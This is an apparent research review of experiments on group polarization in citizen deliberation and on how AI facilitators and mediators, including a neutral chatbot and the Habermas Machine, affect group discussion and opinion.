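The control group makes the results harder to interpret. Its members did not deliberate, yet opponents became more permissive and supporters became less permissive. Regression to the mean could explain this, especially since the researchers picked people whose first answers were some distance from the middle. Answering the survey may also have led some people to read or think more about immigration.

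If whatever moved the control group also affected the people who deliberated, the control group's shift should be subtracted from theirs. That leaves a shift by the end of the day of only 0.18 points for opponents in like-minded groups, compared with 1.30 for opponents in mixed groups. Based on the control group, supporters in like-minded groups should have fallen by about half a point, but they rose slightly, so discussion may have moved them more than half a point toward the extreme.

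The subtraction is rough. For example, opponents in mixed groups happened to start further from the middle than those in like-minded groups, so regression to the mean may have moved them more. The experiment is better evidence that like-minded opponents did not polarize than that discussion made them more permissive. It also suggests that like-minded supporters polarized more than their raw scores show. Relative to the control group, both camps became more permissive, which looks more like a common shift than an amplification of each camp's initial lean.

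A common shift might come from social pressure, since opposition to immigration was likely to meet disapproval in Finland and some opponents may have given answers they thought respectable. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the surveys were anonymous and opponents who deliberated moved more than those in the control group. Opponents in like-minded groups also kept moving after they went home, and three weeks later they were at 6.15, up from 5.05 at the start. But people who spent a day with a moderator on a university campus may have felt more pressure than people who filled in a form at home. The researchers also did not survey the control group again at three weeks, so we don't know how far it had moved by then.

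The researchers invited 183 volunteers who opposed immigration, but only 86 came, compared with about two thirds of the invited supporters. The opponents who stayed away were significantly more hostile to immigration than those who came. The like-minded groups of opponents were therefore milder than they would have been with full attendance, and stronger opponents might have moved the others toward more extreme views.

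### The same discussion with and without rules

Every group in the immigration experiment had rules and a moderator, so the experiment could not show whether these had prevented polarization. A second Finnish experiment, in November 2014, tested this directly. Its groups discussed the status of Swedish, a national language and compulsory school subject that is the first language of a small minority.

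In one experiment, free discussion made like-minded groups more extreme, but discussion with rules and a moderator did not. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) and *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) both report this result from the same experiment, so neither independently confirms the other.

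The participants were Finnish speakers who either clearly favoured the position of Swedish or clearly opposed it, and they met only with people who shared their view. The researchers randomly assigned them to discussions where a moderator enforced a set of rules or to discussions with no rules, where the moderator was present but did not steer the conversation. All groups received the same factual information and talked for two hours, either face to face or by video.

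Under the rules, members were asked to give reasons, treat one another with respect and let everyone take part equally. They were also told that nobody had the final truth on the matter, reminded that other people in society disagreed with them, and asked to try to see things from other people's positions. These last three rules brought opposing views into the discussion in like-minded groups.

Lindell and colleagues report results for 187 people, again on a scale from 0 to 14, where a higher score means a more favourable view of Swedish.

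| Starting view | Discussion | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Swedish | Free | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Against Swedish | Rules and moderator | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| For Swedish | Free | 10.18 | +0.37 |
| For Swedish | Rules and moderator | 10.24 | −0.03 |

In free discussion, supporters and opponents of Swedish both moved further in the direction they already leaned. In discussion with rules and a moderator, opponents moved toward the middle and supporters hardly moved. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this difference, since it should affect both kinds of discussion about equally. General pressure to approve of Swedish cannot explain it either, because opponents in free discussion became less favourable.

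The effects varied between questions. After a discussion with rules, opponents agreed more that having two languages benefits Finland's economy, while those who had talked freely agreed less. Supporters who had followed the rules became more willing to make Swedish optional in schools, while those who had talked freely became slightly less willing. But opinions on some broader matters, such as whether it would be sad if Swedish disappeared from Finland, changed little after either kind of discussion.

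All of these shifts were small. With both camps combined, free discussion moved people outward by 0.31 points and discussion with rules moved them inward by 0.16. On the scale from 0 to 1, these shifts are about 0.02 and 0.01. Even with the lenient standard of significance that Lindell and colleagues used (one-sided tests at the 10% level), the shift among opponents in free discussion was not significant. As in much of the older research, the tests also did not account for which group people had talked in. The difference between the two formats is better supported than the shift in either camp.

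### Why Colorado and Finland differ

The Colorado groups polarized much more than any of the Finnish ones. Each group's members came from the same city and were asked to seek a consensus in little time, with no rules, moderator or briefing. The Finnish immigration experiment differed in all these respects, so comparing the two cannot show which differences mattered.

In the experiment on Swedish, the groups that talked freely became slightly more extreme even though they had a briefing and two hours for a single topic, so information and time are not enough to prevent polarization. These groups also did not have to agree on anything, so groups can polarize without having to reach consensus. The need for consensus may still help explain why the shifts in Colorado were so much larger.

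Only the combination of rules and a moderator has direct experimental support. The Finnish researchers did not test the two separately, so either might have produced most of the result. Sunstein and his colleagues had earlier written that outside administrators or independent information might weaken or strengthen the effect they found in Colorado.

People often know some arguments against their own view but have little reason to mention them among allies. A rule that asks them to consider other positions gives them a reason, which could make the discussion less one-sided. In the immigration experiment, members also did not know that their group was like-minded, so they may have tried to give reasons that would persuade an opponent.

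Group identity probably matters too. Karpowitz and colleagues note that groups are most likely to polarize when members are aware of a shared identity and meet regularly while avoiding competing views. The members of the Finnish groups were strangers who met for a day at most. A party branch or a campaign group has a history and opponents, and its members may lose friends if they change their minds. Lindell and colleagues accept that opinions in such groups may be harder to shift, though they think rules might still work if people followed them for longer.

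Like-minded groups therefore do not always drift, and when they do, the shift can be very small. But the favourable results come from temporary groups in one country, and the most hostile members had often stayed at home.

### Who would join a body without AI?

An unassisted body can become an enclave without anyone planning it. If people can choose between a body that uses AI and one that does not, those who are wary of AI may tend to choose the one without it. The members of the two bodies could then hold different views before deliberation began.

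Suppose half the population is wary of AI, and their support for strict AI regulation averages 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for everyone else. If wary people make up 70% of the AI-free body and 30% of the assisted one, average support will start at 0.64 in the first and 0.56 in the second. That gap of 0.08 is several times larger than the shift that free discussion produced in the experiment on Swedish, and neither the advisers nor the discussion would have caused it.

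Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, provide some evidence on who might choose a body that uses AI and who might choose one that doesn't. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the adult population of Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour. Three descriptions, selected at random, said that AI would do the task, and the other three said that humans would. After each description, people rated their interest in taking part from 1 to 7.

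When humans did the task, 47.4% of ratings were above the midpoint, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. People also expected a discussion with AI to be lower quality. Among those who had at least once shown little or no interest in taking part with AI, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

AI put some people off much more than others. On average, it lowered interest by 0.30 points. Each additional point of perceived risk from AI, also on a seven-point scale, increased this drop by about 0.13. For someone who rated the risks two points above average but was otherwise typical, the drop would be about 0.55, compared with only 0.05 for someone two points below average. The drop was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, and the most enthusiastic preferred the AI version.

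This supports the concern that people given a free choice would sort themselves by their attitudes to AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that the resulting divide would cut across familiar ones such as education and social status. If so, organizers could match two bodies on age, sex and schooling and still have one that was much warier of AI than the other.

However, a body run by humans would not necessarily be an enclave of people wary of AI. In the appendix to their preprint, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report that, other things being equal, interest in discussions run by humans rose by 0.08 points for each additional point of perceived AI risk, but by 0.20 for each additional point of perceived AI benefit. People who are hopeful about AI seem keener on online deliberation in general.

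The same figures imply that interest in AI-run discussions falls by about 0.05 for each point of perceived risk and rises by 0.27 for each point of perceived benefit. If organizers recruited for each body separately, the AI-assisted body might therefore be less typical, because it would attract enthusiasts and lose some people who are wary of AI. A gap between the bodies could then come partly from who joined the assisted one.

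The German survey measured interest in an imaginary event, which is a weak guide to attendance. In the immigration experiment, more than half of the invited opponents stayed away even though they had volunteered. Survey respondents did not have to choose between two bodies, and the AI they read about acted mostly as a moderator rather than an adviser. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025, as many more people now use AI. Most importantly, the respondents never deliberated, so the survey cannot show whether a body of people wary of AI would become more extreme.

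Whether an AI-free body would drift probably depends on the subject and on how the organizers run the discussion. Wariness of AI may have little to do with people's views on bus routes, so the members might not be like-minded on that subject. On the regulation of AI, they would tend to share an opinion. If the organizers advertised the body as one for people who reject AI, the members might also come to share an identity, which would make polarization more likely. Rules and a moderator could reduce the risk, judging by the experiment on Swedish.

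Organizers can avoid most of the sorting by recruiting only people who are willing to join either body and then assigning them by lot. They should announce the assignments as late as possible, because people who learn early that they will be working with AI may drop out. Asking everyone beforehand about their attitudes to AI would show whether the people who attended the two bodies still differed in those attitudes. But this way of recruiting would exclude people who refuse to work with AI from both bodies, so the comparison could not show how they would have deliberated.

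## Which designs keep an unassisted group from drifting?

In the Finnish experiment on the status of Swedish, like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely but not when they had rules and a moderator. Many mini-publics use further safeguards. In a Deliberative Poll, a format the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, organizers draw a random sample of the public and divide it at random into small groups. Participants read a balanced briefing, discuss it in their groups with a moderator who gives no opinions, and question a panel of experts who hold opposing views. They answer the same questionnaire in private before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

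### Twenty-one Deliberative Polls

The largest study of drift in such groups comes from Luskin and colleagues, who combined 21 Deliberative Polls held between 1994 and 2009. Eleven took place in the United States and five in Britain, on subjects such as crime, health care and the future of the British monarchy. About 6,000 people took part, in nearly 400 small groups. The researchers counted each group's opinion on each issue separately, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. (The text of the study mentions 372 groups and its table lists 397, but only the table's figures multiply out to 2,601.)

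| What happened to a group's opinion | Share of pairs | Average change on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Spread of views fell | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Moved toward the men's starting view | 46.4% | +0.008 |
| Moved toward the better educated members' starting view | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Moved toward the higher earners' starting view | 48.5% | 0.000 |

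In Colorado, 26 of 30 discussions moved outward. Here fewer than half did, and the average index shows moderation so slight that four or five people in a group of 20 could produce it by moving inward by 0.1 each. Groups also did not routinely adopt the views of their more advantaged members. Men and women moved toward each other, as did people with more and less education and people with higher and lower incomes. In each case, the advantaged side moved slightly further.

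Individual answers did change, by an average of 0.203 in one direction or the other, and group means moved by an average of 0.092. Part of the group movement is noise, because the mean of a group of 15 would move by roughly 0.05 even if its members changed their answers at random by an average of 0.203. Still, a single well-run group can easily finish a tenth of the scale from where it began. These movements cancel out only across many groups, so a small average shift is weak assurance for a comparison that relies on one small unassisted body.

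Luskin and colleagues take the near-even split as a sign that members mostly weighed the merits, since a wish for approval should have pushed most groups toward the extremes. They attribute the slight tilt toward moderation to influences on members before the discussion. If one-sided company and media push opinions toward the extremes slightly more strongly than inattention holds them near the middle, good discussion should move slightly more groups toward the middle than away from it. This is plausible, but a slight tilt the other way would have fitted the theory almost as well, with inattention as the stronger force. Regression to the mean could also produce the moderation, because the index takes its sign from the side each group started on and doesn't adjust for chance variation in those first answers.

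An average index near zero can also hide mistakes in opposite directions. Suppose two groups both start at 0.6, and full consideration would take group A to 0.8 and group B to 0.4. Social pressure instead takes A to 0.5 and B to 0.7. Their indices of −0.1 and +0.1 average to zero, although both groups moved the wrong way. Goyal and colleagues point out a similar problem with measures of spread, where a group whose two camps harden can get the same score as one in which many members changed sides after listening to one another.

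Fishkin is one of the study's four authors, and Luskin has published on the method with him since 2000, so they have a stake in the result. They have made the data public, so others can check it. More seriously, the study has no groups that met without the safeguards. Randomly mixed groups might not have drifted much anyway, and the 21 polls cannot show which safeguards, if any, prevented drift.

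### America in One Room

In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions over the same period but did not attend or see the briefing.

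Democrats and Republicans started out sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. Each party's members also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer". The control group hardly changed, so neither the news that month nor being asked twice can explain much of the result.

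| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 |

Both parties moved in the same direction on each of these proposals, and they converged because one moved further. Such a shared shift can coexist with group polarization. In a body with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, average support for the savings bond would have fallen from 4.75 to 2.43. That gives an index of about +0.23, nearly the same as for Colorado Springs on global warming, even though the parties ended up closer together. The shift may still have been reasonable, since Democrats at the event brought up the cost of such proposals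 and the size of the national debt.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants still differed from the control group about a year later, both in how they intended to vote and in how they voted. This suggests that they had not just given agreeable answers at the event. But the control group had no safeguards or discussion, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of all parts of the weekend.

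### Taking the design apart

Each feature of a careful design addresses a particular fault in group discussion. The table includes some features that Deliberative Polls do not normally use.

| Feature | Fault it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to mixed groups | One-sided arguments, shared group identity |
| Balanced briefing | One-sided arguments, neglect of facts that few members know |
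| Moderator or moderation software | Domination by a few members, silence from others |
| Experts who answer questions | Factual mistakes, facts that no member knows |
| Private questionnaires | Conformity |
| No demand for consensus | Pressure to give in to a majority |
| Independent first judgments | Cascades that start with the first speakers |
| Varied speaking order | The same people leading every discussion |
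| Time for private reflection | Opinions that follow other members' reactions |

Luskin and colleagues acknowledge little systematic evidence on what each feature contributes. Several experiments help fill this gap, but most tested whether a feature changes opinions, not whether it improves them.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) reports an experiment inside a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut. All participants received a briefing on two local issues, expanding the airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the groups then discussed the airport first, and the other half started with revenue sharing. Everyone answered a questionnaire before switching topics.

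J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, describes the results in *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. At the halfway point, people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their opinions on it dramatically, while those who had only read about it had not. The invitation, the briefing and casual conversation therefore did little by themselves. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the preceding year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

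The experiment was small, with 133 people. Its sessions also combined group discussion with questions to experts, so the result does not show which of the two changed people's minds.

### Does it matter who is in the group?

If members conform to the people around them, someone placed with conservatives should end up more conservative than a similar person placed with liberals. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues tested this in 2004 and 2005 with 3,128 people in 330 groups across the United States. They randomly assigned people to groups and checked whether the other members' starting opinions affected each person's final answers. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, those opinions had an effect on only 4 of 34 questions. Chance alone would produce one or two such results at the usual 5% threshold.

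Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied 2,793 people who met in 19 American cities on one day in June 2010 to discuss the federal budget deficit. Organizers handed out shuffled table numbers at the door, so some tables leaned left or right by chance. People at more conservative or more liberal tables moved in the direction their table leaned. The researchers attribute this to persuasion rather than conformity, because participants answered the final survey in private and had little reason to pretend.

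The two results may differ because the studies used different statistical methods. Esterling and colleagues combined six survey questions to separate real changes of opinion from random variation in people's answers. When they applied Farrar's simpler method to their own data, the effect of the table was significant on only two of the six questions, and on none after they corrected for multiple tests. Farrar's groups may therefore have influenced their members more than the simpler method could detect.

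Esterling and colleagues conclude that the tables did not polarize, and they found the same pattern in a 2007 event on health care in California. But their main test is narrower than the polarization index. They test whether conservatives respond more and more strongly as their table becomes more conservative, and whether liberals do the reverse. If everyone at a conservative-leaning table moved right by the same amount, the index would count that as polarization but this test would not.

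More encouragingly, participants at the event who found the discussion informative tended to move away from their own side's position, with liberals becoming more open to spending cuts and conservatives to higher taxes on the rich.

Both studies used groups formed at random, which seldom lean very far to one side. When researchers in Finland deliberately assembled like-minded groups, opponents of immigration moved much less toward the middle than opponents in mixed groups did. Random assignment can still produce such groups. If a city is evenly divided, about one in nine ten-person tables will have at least eight people on the same side. If 80% of the city holds the same view, about two thirds of the tables will. Organizers can use the first questionnaire to guarantee each group a mix of views, but they cannot give every group many dissenters if the public has few. Having few dissenters also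 makes it harder for groups to uncover facts that only a few members know.

### Briefings, moderators and experts

A briefing gives every member the same arguments, so the group depends less on what its members happen to know. But participants in New Haven did not change their minds after only reading a briefing, and the free discussions of Swedish drifted even though participants had one. Briefings seem to help only if people use them in a discussion.

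Evidence on moderators is mixed. In two of Farrar's three experiments, the researchers told some moderators to be active and others to be passive, but this made no difference to people's opinions. In the Finnish experiment on the Swedish language, a moderator who enforced rules prevented a small drift. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Farrar's groups already contained a mix of views, while the Finnish groups were like-minded and had more need for someone to raise the other side's arguments. The Finnish moderators also enforced specific rules, such as considering other people's positions, which may have mattered more than how often the moderator spoke.

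Software can replace some of a moderator's work. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform developed at Stanford University that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Members click a button to join a visible speaking queue and have 45 seconds for each turn. The software keeps time and prompts people who have been quiet. A majority of those who respond to a private poll can move the group on to the next topic.

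Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform, which uses software to moderate. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions, and a trial in Nepal found much the same. Every group in the Finnish trial had some form of moderation, so the similar shifts could mean that software moderates as well as people do, or that neither kind of moderation made much difference.

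Experts can correct mistakes that every member shares and supply facts that nobody in the group knows. None of these experiments varied the expert sessions separately, but Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* provides indirect evidence from a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, when citizens' juries usually hear from expert witnesses, than during the formal discussion. Experts may therefore have done much of the persuading in New Haven too.

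Goodin and Niemeyer emphasize private thought, which they call "deliberation within". Their finding supports giving people time to think before they talk, because an opinion formed alone cannot be a reaction to the group. But the finding comes from one jury, and the information phase came first, when jurors had the most left to learn. Reflection also does not reliably reduce extremity, since in at least one experiment unaided written reflection made people's stances more extreme.

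### Private answers and first judgments

Luskin and colleagues argue that organizers should discourage public votes and statements such as "I prefer policy X". Members can discuss what a policy would do, and whether that would be good, without saying which policy they favour. Private questionnaires let them change their minds, or refuse to, without anyone noticing.

The direct evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In two of Farrar's experiments, telling some groups how their members had answered the survey made no difference to later opinions. Members may have been able to guess one another's views from the discussion anyway. Private questionnaires are still essential for distinguishing a group's decision from its members' opinions.

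Removing the demand for consensus should weaken the pressure on minorities. A design that asks for agreement tends to produce it, so convergence in such a group is weak evidence of persuasion. But removing the demand does not fully prevent drift, since the free discussions of the Swedish language drifted without it. It also leaves the group without a collective decision. A Deliberative Poll can end with a set of individual opinions, but a citizens' assembly or a jury has to produce a recommendation or a verdict.

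Organizers can stop early speakers from starting a cascade by collecting everyone's judgment before discussion begins. In the Delphi method, participants, who are usually experts, give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, often over several rounds. Because the estimates are anonymous, status and speaking order have little influence. The summary can still draw people toward a shared mistake, as happened in the experiments where students saw one another's estimates.

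Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested a related idea in Geneva with discussions about whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some participants had to take a position at the outset, some did not, and some had time to reflect first. Opinions changed most among those who did not have to take a position. But they learned nothing measurable, the quality of their discussion was poor, and the group influenced them more than it influenced the others.

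The Geneva result suggests that a large change of opinion isn't a reliable sign of good deliberation. It also seems at odds with the advice to keep people from stating their positions. Having to take a position may protect people from the group's influence because they work out their own view, but stating it publicly may also influence whoever speaks next. Writing down a first judgment in private could protect them without influencing others. The questionnaire at the start of a Deliberative Poll already partly serves this purpose, though people usually answer it before reading the briefing.

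Varying the speaking order is easy and would at least stop the same person from leading every discussion. The queue on the Stanford platform does not do this, because whoever clicks first speaks first. Its developers found that giving quieter members priority was slightly more equitable, but they chose the simple queue because participants could see how it worked. None of these studies tested whether a different order would have led groups to different conclusions.

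### When the organizers steer

The features that protect members from one another also give the organizers more influence over the members. Someone has to decide which arguments go into the briefing, which experts sit on the panel and which proposals the group discusses. The Finnish briefing on immigration, for example, left out crime and unemployment. On the Stanford platform, administrators choose the order of the arguments and which ones members see by default. They can also message individual participants, stop them from speaking or move a group to another part of the agenda.

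Organizers can make an obvious slant in the briefing material less likely by sharing control over it. For the 2010 budget event, the organizers developed the reading material with more than 30 national organizations, both liberal and conservative. For America in One Room, an advisory committee whose members held differing views checked the briefing. But people who disagree about policy may still share assumptions about which options deserve attention.

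Steering by organizers would be hard to detect in the results of the 21 Deliberative Polls, because the polarization index measures whether groups move further in the direction they already leaned and can miss a shift common to all groups. Suppose half the groups start at 0.45 and half at 0.55, and a slanted briefing moves all of them up by 0.1. The groups that started at 0.55 score +0.1 on the index and the others score −0.1. The average is zero and exactly half the groups polarize, which is also what one would expect if the groups had weighed the merits honestly.

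In America in One Room, opinion on all five of the divisive immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants. Participants may have been responding to good arguments, or to people in their groups who had undocumented relatives and friends. The briefing or the experts may also have leaned that way despite the efforts at balance. Comparing participants with the control group cannot separate these explanations, because the control group saw none of the material.

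In a better test, rival teams would write separate briefings, and organizers would assign one to each group at random. If the groups reached similar conclusions with either briefing, the choice of author would probably not explain the shift. Organizers could do the same with panels of experts.

Results from a carefully designed body also generalize less well to ordinary human discussion. Everyday political talk usually involves people who know and agree with one another, and it rarely comes with a briefing or a moderator. Participants in Deliberative Polls are paid, often have their travel and lodging covered, and know that researchers are studying them. An AI-assisted body that outperformed a group of friends in a pub might do no better than a Deliberative Poll. The unassisted body used for comparison therefore has to match the kind of human deliberation that the AI would replace or support.

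### What counts as AI-free?

Moderation software may itself contain AI. On the Stanford platform, a member who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt to speak. Some prompts include a question about the member's view of an argument from the agenda. The software uses language processing to track the conversation and picks the argument the group has discussed least. Human experts vetted the arguments beforehand, but AI helps decide when a member sees one.

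This prompt could counteract two faults in group discussion, one-sided arguments and silence from some members. An AI adviser might help in the same way. If the body without AI already had such prompts, the gap between the two bodies would understate how much AI had changed the discussion.

Gelauff and colleagues describe several other uses of AI, which differ in how much they could influence a group.

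| Use of AI | Could it change what members hear? |
|---|---|
| Live transcripts | Hardly |
| Flagging abusive language | Occasionally, if a human supervisor intervenes |
| Prompts that name a neglected argument | Yes, if the member brings it up |
| Combining groups' questions for the experts | Yes, because it affects which questions the experts answer |
| Drafting an agenda for human experts to check | Yes, before the discussion starts |

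If "unassisted" means that no AI advises, mediates or facilitates, a group that receives these prompts is not unassisted, even if it has no chatbot and its members talk only to one another. Organizers can replace the prompts with their own fixed texts. They would also need people to write the agenda and choose the questions for the experts. Transcripts that nobody uses until after the event are less of a concern.

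How strict the baseline should be depends on the research question. Researchers who want to know how people deliberate without AI should remove all tools that affect what members hear. If they want to know what an AI adviser adds to current practice, they can leave the same moderation software in both bodies. In either case, they need to record the software's version and settings, since the Stanford platform has changed repeatedly since 2018.

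Participants can also use AI on their own. Someone who joins from home can ask a chatbot about the topic in another window or between sessions, and a moderator is unlikely to notice. Meeting in person makes this harder during the discussion but not overnight. Organizers can ask about AI use in the final private questionnaire, although some participants may not admit breaking a rule.

The effect of the prompts is easier to measure. The Stanford software skips some prompts at random so that its developers can see how well they work. Researchers could use the same feature to check whether neglected arguments come up more often after a prompt. To learn whether the prompts change a group's conclusions, researchers would have to switch the prompts off for whole groups chosen at random.

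## Do AI advisers correct these group errors or add their own?

Researchers have begun to compare groups that deliberate with and without AI. The AI in these experiments mostly questions members, drafts statements for them or suggests arguments. It rarely gives its own opinion, so the results show more about AI as a facilitator than as an adviser.

### A chatbot before the discussion

The clearest test comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three kinds of preparation, then had them discuss a policy in 391 groups of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

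Everyone read a neutral briefing on one policy and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some people talked with a chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and the control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present.

The chatbot asked people what they thought and why, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. People who wrote alone answered the same questions. The chatbot was instructed not to argue for either side, praise anyone's view or try to make anyone less extreme, and it could not look up facts.

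Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages for qualities such as giving reasons, responding to counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations above the control group, so about 62% of them scored higher than the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations above the groups whose members had written alone. Writing alone had no detectable effect, so the benefit seems to come from the exchange with the chatbot and not just from time to think.

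The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38, compared with 0.04 in one-sided groups). But only 88 groups were one-sided, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as in mixed groups. This gap in the evidence matters because one-sided groups are the most likely to polarize.

The same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and rated the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to ways of speaking that people picked up from the chatbot. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores (correlation 0.88). On a sample of 108 messages, human raters agreed fairly well with Gemma about overall quality (0.70), but hardly at all about respect for the groups a policy affects (0.05). High scores also don't show that a group reached the right conclusion, since a group can argue politely and thoroughly and still be wrong.

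After writing alone, people held views 0.14 standard deviations more extreme than those of the control group. Li and colleagues measured this before the discussion, so it is not group polarization. The evidence is weak, because this was one of 18 comparisons and would not be statistically significant after correcting for that number. If the effect is real, asking members of an unassisted body to reflect in writing might make their views slightly more extreme before they meet.

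### Did the chatbot steer anyone?

The chatbot changed when people revised their opinions, but not how much they revised them overall.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during preparation | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against during preparation | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change during preparation, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
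| Average change from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

People who had used the chatbot moved more before the discussion and less during it, but neither the total change nor its direction differed between the three conditions. On average, participants moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against work requirements, and hardly moved on public broadcasting. Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

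Equal totals alone would be poor evidence that an adviser didn't push the group in one direction. If five people in a group of ten move up one point and five move down one point, the average size of the change is one point, but the group's average opinion stays the same. If an adviser pushes all ten up one point, the average size of the change is still one point, but the group's average opinion rises by one point. The matching directions are therefore stronger evidence than the matching totals, and together they make a large push on these policies unlikely.

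Support for facial recognition fell among people who had used the chatbot, but it also fell in the control group, who had watched a video. Something other than the chatbot must have caused most of the drop, perhaps the briefing or the discussion. Without the control group, an observer could easily have blamed the AI.

The experiment could still have missed a small push from the chatbot, because only about 125 people in each condition discussed each policy. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, it could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points between two conditions. That is 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, as large as the French pupils' shift on de Gaulle. The chatbot might also have pushed people in opposite directions, which would leave the averages unchanged.

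The result applies to a chatbot designed to be neutral, whereas ordinary assistants answer questions, supply facts and often make recommendations. Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully neutral system could subtly steer opinion, and that their findings do not rule this out in future.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known earlier experiments used an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on political questions with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

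Members of a small group, usually five people, never talk to one another during the process. Each privately writes a short opinion, and one language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in response, and members rank those too.

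To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

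AI mediation also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points after mediation. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 further groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

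Those 75 groups do not represent an unassisted body well, because their members could not discuss anything. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had watched the video could talk, and the distance between the most extreme members of their groups shrank by 0.37 points. Human mediation may also work as well as AI mediation. In an exploratory finding, members' views converged to a similar degree when they preferred the human mediator's statement. A difference between groups with an AI mediator and groups with no mediator could therefore be due to mediation in general rather than to AI.

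The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. On average, members' ratings moved toward the side most of the group already supported. This is group polarization in the sense used here, and it happened in the groups that had AI. Whether it was an error depends on why members changed their ratings, as in any other group.

The machine did not cause this movement by leaving out the minority's views. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a line between the two sides, and so estimated how much the statements reflected each side. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after members' criticisms. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move further toward the majority.

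Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to move the same way across groups. For example, support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit did not change.

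Steering by the AI adviser would produce a common shift like this, but so would good arguments. The assembly had no unassisted groups to help separate the two. Tessler and colleagues instead checked whether groups moved further toward agreement when the AI's statements leaned more toward agreement than their members' opinions did. They found no clear link. But this test compares groups with one another, so it would miss a lean that all the statements shared. It would also miss steering by persuasive wording that did not change where a statement fell between the two sides. The mix of results is somewhat reassuring, because a system with a simple political slant would be unlikely to favour both easier asylum and more national pride.

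In a later paper on the system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, much the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election. They also see the election as a safeguard, because organizers can choose and publish the rule for combining votes, and could use it to give minorities more weight. But they accept that language models are opaque and unpredictable, and call for continuous checks that a mediator represents people faithfully.

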